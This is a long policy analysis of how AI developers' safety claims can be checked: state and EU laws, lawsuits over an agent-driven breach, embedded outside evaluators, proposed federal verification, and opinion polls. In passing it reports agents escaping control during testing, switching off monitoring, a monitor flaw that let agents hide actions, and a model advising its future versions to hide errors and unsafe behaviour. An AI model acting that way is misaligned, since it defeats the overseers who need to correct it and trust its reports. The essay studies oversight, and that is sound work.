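Five weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. Nolan (2026) describes the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Its framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without them.

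OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It also had no definitive test for the ability and relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

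Outsiders could make this complaint only because OpenAI had published both its framework and a report on the model. But when a law holds a company to a policy the company wrote, any ambiguity in the policy carries over into what the law requires. A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to promise less or to word its promises more vaguely. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and California had apparently imposed no penalty under SB 53 by early December.

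### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, so officials could have acted against a company that was honest but careless. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and they then removed the ban on release. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and creates an office to oversee them.

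The EU's AI Act goes further than either. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

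The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether deliberately or through negligence, so a company that believed what it wrote can still be liable. Of these laws, the EU's depends least on the companies' honesty, though the Commission still needs some reason to investigate.

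### Lawsuits over assurances of safety

Consumer-protection law also punishes false claims about AI, as it does false claims about cars or medicines. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. These demands are part of an inquiry and do not amount to an accusation.

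On 1 June Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while disregarding warnings from its own experts. By November at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children. These cases may establish how literally courts will take a developer's claim that a product is safe, though they have little to do with loss of control.

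The break-in at Hugging Face led to a case about AI control. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law. The Iowa Attorney General's Office said the company had downplayed the breach and been vague about it in public. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and sued on 16 November.

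Bonta's first claim is that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His other claim, public nuisance, is that careless testing endangered other people, and it does not require a false statement. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

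California brought the suit under its general law on unfair competition, which allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint once, each defendant would owe about $200,000, though a different way of counting might produce a far higher total. SB 53 provides only for fines, and Bonta may care more about the other remedies available under the unfair competition law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that he wants OpenAI to give up profits from any misconduct and wants the court to order changes in how the company operates.

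OpenAI told California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state relied on the company's own count of its failures, even though it had issued subpoenas. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering them with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

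Bonta also cited OpenAI's own disclosure in October that its agents could switch off monitoring. If officials use such admissions in court, companies may publish fewer of them. Mandatory disclosure reduces this problem, provided that companies face worse consequences for hiding an incident than for admitting it. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta told an audience in September he was examining Anthropic too, so OpenAI may not be the only company weighing what to reveal.

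### Warnings to investors

Anthropic's listing documents fall under stricter rules than its blog posts. In the United States, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement or left out material information it needed to include. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

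Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus, which leaked in late September, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Although it was addressing people whose money it wanted, the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic means it, because a company can lose a lawsuit for leaving a risk out and seldom loses one for listing too many. Its lawyers would probably have included this risk even if they thought it remote. An assurance in the same document, for example that the company can contain its models, would be better evidence, because investors could sue over it if it proved false. But nobody can bring such a suit until Anthropic sells shares to the public. At the time of the leak it was aiming to list as early as November, but it had not done so by the middle of that month.

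### What employees may disclose

All these rules work poorly when a company doesn't disclose a problem, because officials rarely ask about problems they have never heard of. Employees often know about such problems. On the day of the White House Accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

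SB 53 bars developers from preventing or punishing reports by certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to their directors every quarter. Employees can sue for retaliation themselves. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

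The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. The protection also applies only to reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

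Outside evaluators and journalists are not on that list. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, said the company objected to how he communicated with the evaluator METR. If so, this part of SB 53 would probably not have protected him, even though METR was investigating the kind of incident the law is about. It would have protected him if he had taken a well-founded concern about catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, but many employees would be much more reluctant to contact a prosecutor than to talk to an evaluator they already work with.

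### Honest mistakes and withdrawn promises

Better enforcement of these rules would make lying riskier, but companies can also be honestly mistaken. If a regulator had asked Anthropic in March whether its hacking exercises were cut off from the internet, the company would have sincerely but wrongly said yes. The legal question would then be whether Anthropic's belief was reasonable, under SB 53, or whether the company had been negligent, under the EU's act. A fine for negligence can make a company check more carefully next time, but a regulator wouldn't know to impose one until somebody had found the mistake.

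Companies can also withdraw a promise before they break it. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to persuade anyone that the justification is good. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in November 2025 that a company could discard a safety commitment in this way. Three months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and published its reasons.

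## Outside evaluators and the power to stop a model

Penalties for false statements cannot expose a mistake that the company itself has not noticed. Somebody else has to look for it, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outsiders more room to do so. An outside check can replace trust in the developer only if it passes five tests:

- Access: the evaluators can see the models, records and staff they need, including what the company would prefer to hide.
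- Competence: they can recognise a problem, even in a model that behaves better when it detects a test.
- Money: their income and careers do not depend on the company they judge.
- Publication: they may tell the public what they found, and say when the company has kept something out.
- Power: somebody can act on their findings, if necessary by stopping the model.

Anthropic published a similar list of requirements in October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The list included expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, but it did not require that anyone have the power to act.

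A check that does fairly well on all five tests can still be weak. Suppose a developer has left out a safeguard. The evaluators must see the evidence, understand it, be willing to report it, be free to report it, and get someone to act. If they have an 80% chance at each step, given success at the earlier ones, the developer installs the safeguard only 33% of the time. In the earlier example of a developer that has its safeguards in place with probability 0.6, this check would lower the chance of losing control from 43% to about 31%. With a 98% chance at each step, the chance of losing control would fall to about 9%.

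### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, would work inside the company as evaluators. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

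METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions in those narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

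The arrangement is therefore strong on publication, but the exception for architecture could matter more for access than it seems to. If Anthropic adopted a design that made its models' reasoning harder to read, METR's freedom to warn the public might depend on how broadly Anthropic interpreted that exception.

Six people may also be too few. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that employee-level access brings an employee's volume of reading, and that a small team which also designs its own tests will leave something unreviewed. More money would not quickly solve this. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers, according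 to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

The arrangement is weakest in the power it gives METR, which cannot delay a release whatever it finds. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. When Dario Amodei first proposed the arrangement, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and it still can. METR's only leverage is publicity, which has some force now that the team's presence is widely known. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after an unfavourable report, the public could reasonably assume the worst, as Milgrom's buyer does when a salesman withholds information.

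### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
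| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A broader review of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

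These assessors can see things that outsiders normally cannot, such as unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour, but they have much less access than employees do. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who helped uncover the agents on the German wiki, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

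The assessors' scope is also narrow. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment but got only one training run. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

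OpenAI can redact confidential information from the reports and ask the assessors to delay publication, but it has agreed not to demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it, such as that a safeguard was switched off, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the employee said.

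From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, which is good evidence that outsiders with access find things insiders miss. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. By contrast, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR could tell readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the repairs, so the public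 had to rely on OpenAI's word.

OpenAI can be rid of an assessor by letting its agreement expire. The safety and security committee of OpenAI's board can still act on what assessors find. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested that the company delay a model and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee made the requests. An assessor's warning could lead to another delay, but the decision would still belong to people whose duties are to OpenAI.

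### How independent METR is

METR now evaluates both companies, so its independence from them matters a great deal. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before founding METR, and its staff also include former Anthropic employees. Several of its donors have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reported that some outside evaluators had come under attack for such ties by mid-September.

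Gyges argues that METR's personal ties to AI companies' employees would probably require it to recuse itself from auditing Anthropic if it were held to the standard for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

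METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. But it does use large amounts of free model access from the companies it evaluates. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

Donors to METR who fear a catastrophe may welcome alarming results, which is a reason to check its warnings. There is also reason to check its assurances, because evaluators who have friends at Anthropic, or hope to work there, have a motive to be lenient. METR has sometimes criticised the companies it evaluates, for instance when it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research, but nobody can know how often it has softened a criticism.

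*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced similar links beyond METR, among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. A METR board member, for example, was previously a founding adviser of Transluce. The forum has an independence standard, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found that its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also noted that evaluators have a reason to be gentle with a company if they want it to invite them back, which the standard cannot address. METR still faces this pressure even though it refuses the companies' money, because without access it would have much less to publish.

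Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency (NSA), proposed a remedy. AI companies would disclose what they pay their reviewers and on what terms. They would also fund a separate nonprofit grantmaker to pay the evaluators, so that an evaluator could judge a company harshly without losing a fee from it. Experts on loan from the companies would work under conflict-of-interest rules. Congress would authorise a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body with legal powers, to certify evaluators and to set and enforce rules.

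The grantmaker would help evaluators that now depend on the companies' fees. It would do less for METR, which already gets its money elsewhere and mainly needs access that no company can withdraw. Nguyen asks for guaranteed access too, and a body with legal powers could provide it. But a self-regulatory organisation would let the companies help write the rules, so people who fear regulatory capture would want to know who appoints its board.

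### What Boeing and the nuclear plants teach

Amodei has proposed the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model for regulating AI. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees certify much of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees had excellent access and knew the aircraft well, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the respondents doing this work perceived potential undue pressure.

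Boeing equipped the MAX with software that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing later made the software much more powerful, and the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. The officials' access and competence had not made up for their dependence on the company.

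The FAA also had the power to ground the MAX, but did not use it after the first crash, in October 2018. The agency estimated after that crash that the MAX would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash followed in March 2019.

Bak-Coleman notes that nuclear power offers a closer parallel to embedded evaluators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own resident inspectors at each working plant and rotates them out after some years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. Its rules require a plant to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Employees may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. METR's team at Anthropic has office space and much of the same access, but only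 because Anthropic chooses to provide them.

The plants also pay most of the NRC's costs. This does much less harm than Boeing's payroll did, because the law sets the fees and a plant cannot withhold them from an inspector it dislikes. An industry can therefore pay for its own oversight and still pass the money test, as long as no company can use payment as a reward.

Even resident inspectors have missed serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of steel to hold back the pressure. The NRC had wanted plants at risk of cracks in that area to check for them by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency did so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.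 So a regulator with full formal powers can still be reluctant to use them when a shutdown is expensive, and stopping a leading AI model would be very expensive.

### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed giving AI evaluators legal status. They published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier models that covers one part of that draft (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*).

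The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not edit the report first. The developer could redact the public version, but officials could challenge the redactions. The department would write the rules on conflicts of interest.

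This would pass the tests of access and publication far better than the voluntary arrangements do. Whether it would pass the test of money is more doubtful, because each developer would choose its own verifier and might prefer a lenient one. Fathom, the group that devised the model, replies that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work did not hold up. The bill does allow this when a model that the verifier approved turns out to fall short. But catastrophes are rare even among badly checked models. If a careless verifier approved a model with a 1% chance per year of causing one, there would be about a 90% chance that no catastrophe exposed the verifier within ten years. The threat of losing a licence would therefore keep verifiers careful only if officials also checked their methods, as the bill empowers them to do.

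Industry critics attacked the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing into law detailed technical standards that would soon be out of date. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first assessment might not begin until the middle of 2028. Officials would have until the end of June 2027 to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire a verifier.

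A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk could not stop the model itself, but would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, and defines "imminent" as "present or impending". The Secretary's provisional order would take effect at once and last up to 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and a court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Disobeying an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

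The government therefore bears the burden of proof, but that burden is fairly light, and the model stays suspended during the dispute. A verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, while the Secretary must find that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A model could fail the verifier's standard without meeting the Secretary's, and the bill does not say that a bad report alone blocks a release.

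### Who has to prove the danger

Amodei went further in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under his plan, qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risks unacceptable based on the tests, with protections against political favouritism.

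He did not say clearly whether the developer would have to prove a model safe or officials would have to prove it dangerous. He wrote that a model should not be on the market if it fails to meet high standards of safety, which suggests that the burden is on the developer, as it is on an aircraft manufacturer that wants the FAA to certify a new design. But he also wrote that the government could act once somebody had determined that the risk was unacceptable, which suggests that the burden is on officials.

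Anthropic was circulating a bill in Congress by October, and Politico published it on the 16th. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. They also objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic answered that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

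The two bills differ more sharply over the role of the court than over state laws. The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for AI developers, and a narrower clause on state laws would not change who has to prove the danger. A reasonable argument for Anthropic's version is that a judge would provide some protection against an official who used safety as a pretext, and the Pentagon had threatened the company in February. But judges would need time to understand the evidence, and Amodei himself had said in June that policy moves too slowly for AI.

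| Design | Who bears the burden of proof | What stops a model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements with evaluators | Nobody | The company's own decision |
| FRONTIER Act | The government, at a hearing after the model is suspended | Adequate evidence of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's June proposal | Unclear | A government judgement, after outside tests, that the risk is unacceptable |
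| Anthropic's leaked bill | The government, in court | A showing of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Aircraft certification | The manufacturer | Failure to show that the design meets the safety standards |

The burden of proof decides the outcome when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is with AI. OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. This is worrying, but officials and the company could easily disagree about whether it shows an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose the evidence suggests a 10% chance that a model is catastrophically dangerous. The model would stay on sale if officials had to show that it was more likely dangerous than not, but it would not be released if the developer had to show that the chance was below 1%.

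Putting the burden of proof on developers would make users wait needlessly for 90 of every 100 models with that evidence against them, because those 90 would be safe. David Sacks's fear of long queues for approval is a fear of such delays. Whether they are worth accepting depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model and how far the harm could be reversed, so people who fear a loss of control accept more delay than people who expect reversible accidents.

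Distrust of developers is a separate reason to make them prove that their models are safe. Developers hold most of the evidence, so if officials have to prove that a model is dangerous, a developer gains by keeping poor records and by not running tests that might go badly. If the developer has to prove safety, missing evidence counts against the developer, as it does against the seller in Milgrom's model of the sceptical buyer. Amodei had moved some way towards this position by the end of November, when he asked for a power to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

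### A discovery that nobody outside can inspect

Publication is sometimes dangerous. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms. The companies told the US government before the announcement and are withholding their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

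To a sceptic this looks like the Mythos announcement again, since it advertises the models' power and customers cannot check it, but this time government agencies had also spoken. On 2 December the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

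Bayes' rule shows how much this can help. Suppose a reader who has heard only the companies gives their claim a 50% chance of being true. An agency that checks such claims would confirm a true one 95% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, so its confirmation raises the estimate to 95%. If the reader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the agency is just repeating what others told it, the estimate rises only to 80%. The reader therefore needs some idea of whether the agency saw the mathematics, but does not need to see it personally. Confirmation from British cryptographers is a second opinion if they worked through the result themselves, but adds much less if they relied on American colleagues.

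The agencies do well on some of the five tests. They employ expert cryptographers, and checking a mathematical weakness is usually easier than finding one. Taxpayers fund them, and they can tell government networks to change their systems. But they also have their own interests. Intelligence agencies exploit weak cryptography as well as repair it, and documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in an American standard for generating random numbers. An agency that wanted to exploit the new weaknesses would have preferred silence, which makes the warning easier to believe.

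The same reasoning makes the reassurance harder to judge, because the companies and American and British officials all have reason to avoid a panic, whether or not the danger is immediate. Confirmation that the mathematics is sound also does not show how much of the work the models did alone, or whether the companies can keep the details from thieves. The companies' conduct is some further evidence, since both brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, which requires time and money. Beyond that, the public has to trust that the agencies looked carefully and would say so if the threat grew.

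Mathematics could reduce the need to trust the companies. If the weaknesses allow a practical attack, outsiders could give the companies an encrypted message to break. If a weakness is still theoretical, a company could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. The proof would probably have to name the algorithm, which could help attackers find the weakness. It also could not rule out that an attacker has already found it. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure and against slowing research.

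## How the public and political camps combine the two positions

In the autumn of 2026 most Americans distrusted the people who run AI companies, and most also worried about what AI might do. Politicians, executives and campaigners were more divided. Holding both attitudes could be popular and still be unreasonable, but surveys can show whether people who distrust AI companies' leaders usually fear AI or feel calm about it.

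### What the autumn polls asked

Reuters/Ipsos came closest to asking about both attitudes at once. In its poll of 1,277 American adults, which ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People with that worry doubt the companies' efforts and think AI could do serious harm. But the harm they have in mind could be unemployment or fraud, so the question does not measure fear of losing control of AI.

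A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC did ask about control, and about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and that 64% of them thought AI was developing too quickly. The question about control measures how much people value it, not how likely they think humans are to lose it. Most airline passengers would call it extremely important for the pilots to stay in control, even if they never worry about flying.

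CBS News and YouGov asked more directly about AI systems that act on their own. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most of the 2,051 adults surveyed from 16 to 18 September worried that AI models would do this and harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Respondents tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which of the two dangers worried them more. In its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents.

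An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked about a longer list of risks. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. In the same poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which is close to the passive form of loss of control. More Americans may therefore fear losing control gradually than fear a rogue system, although the September dispute was mostly about rogue systems.

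The wording of these questions greatly affects the answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, more than twice the share who called extinction a high risk in the ABC poll. The results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may be very concerned without calling the risk high.

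The firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. About half thought that AI executives sincerely believed their warnings that AI could destroy humanity, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. By comparison, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even if everyone who dismissed the warnings as marketing also distrusted the leaders, about 48% of the public would distrust the leaders without dismissing the warnings as marketing. This figure is rough because it combines two polls, but it suggests that many people separate whether executives mean their warnings from whether they will behave well.

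### Whether the same people hold both views

The Reuters/Ipsos and AP-NORC polls do not show how many people hold both views, because they questioned different people about different things. If one sample had given both results, with 73% doubting the companies and 80% caring about human control, at least 53% would have held both views, since at most 47% (27% plus 20%) could have lacked one or both.

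Quinnipiac asked the same people both questions, 1,202 of them according to Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. Since 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders and 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% must have held both views. The combination is therefore common, but these totals don't show whether distrust makes concern more likely, because they could occur whether distrustful people were more or less likely than others to be concerned.

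| Share holding both views | Concerned, among the 74% with little or no trust | Concerned, among the other 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 47%, the lowest possible | 64% | 100% |
| 54%, if the views are unrelated | 73% | 73% |
| 73%, the highest possible | 99% | 0% |

In the first row, distrustful people are less worried than everyone else, as one would expect if most people thought that distrust undermines the fear. In the last row, almost everyone who is worried is also distrustful. Researchers have to compare each person's two answers to find out which row is closer to the truth.

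In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023 about their trust in the AI industry and the risks they saw in AI. To measure trust, they asked how far people trusted AI companies, whether they trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. To measure perceived risk, they asked how far people agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that it might harm them personally, people in the USA and future generations.

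People who trusted the industry less clearly tended to see more risk, though there were many exceptions. The correlation was about −0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect inverse relation. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 63% of the less trusting half of the public would be in the more worried half, compared with 37% of the more trusting half.

This result counts against the idea that the public fears AI mainly because it believes the companies. If so, the people who trusted the companies most should have been the most afraid. The survey took place in the months when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction, so their warnings were in the news.

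The correlation probably overstates the relation, though. Someone who doubts that an AI's creators can control all its future versions is already expressing a fear of losing control, but Bullock and colleagues counted that answer as a lack of trust, so the correlation is partly between two measures of the same worry. The survey also cannot show what causes what. Distrust may make people fear the technology, fear of the technology may make them distrust its makers, or a general dislike of new technology may produce both. None of the survey's four questions about risk mentioned loss of control.

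In the survey, people who saw greater risk from AI were more supportive of slowing it down and of banning systems smarter than humans. People who distrusted the industry were also more supportive of bans, but not when Bullock and colleagues compared people who saw equal risk. Distrust still predicted somewhat more support for a slowdown in that comparison. So people who distrust the companies seem to want bans mostly because they also see more danger, while some may want a slowdown simply because they do not think the companies should set the pace.

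Trust in government followed a different pattern. People who said they trusted governments saw less risk in AI. But among people who saw equal risk and trusted the industry and its products equally, those with more confidence in government were more willing to slow AI down or ban it. Someone who fears AI but thinks officials are incompetent has less reason to ask for a law.

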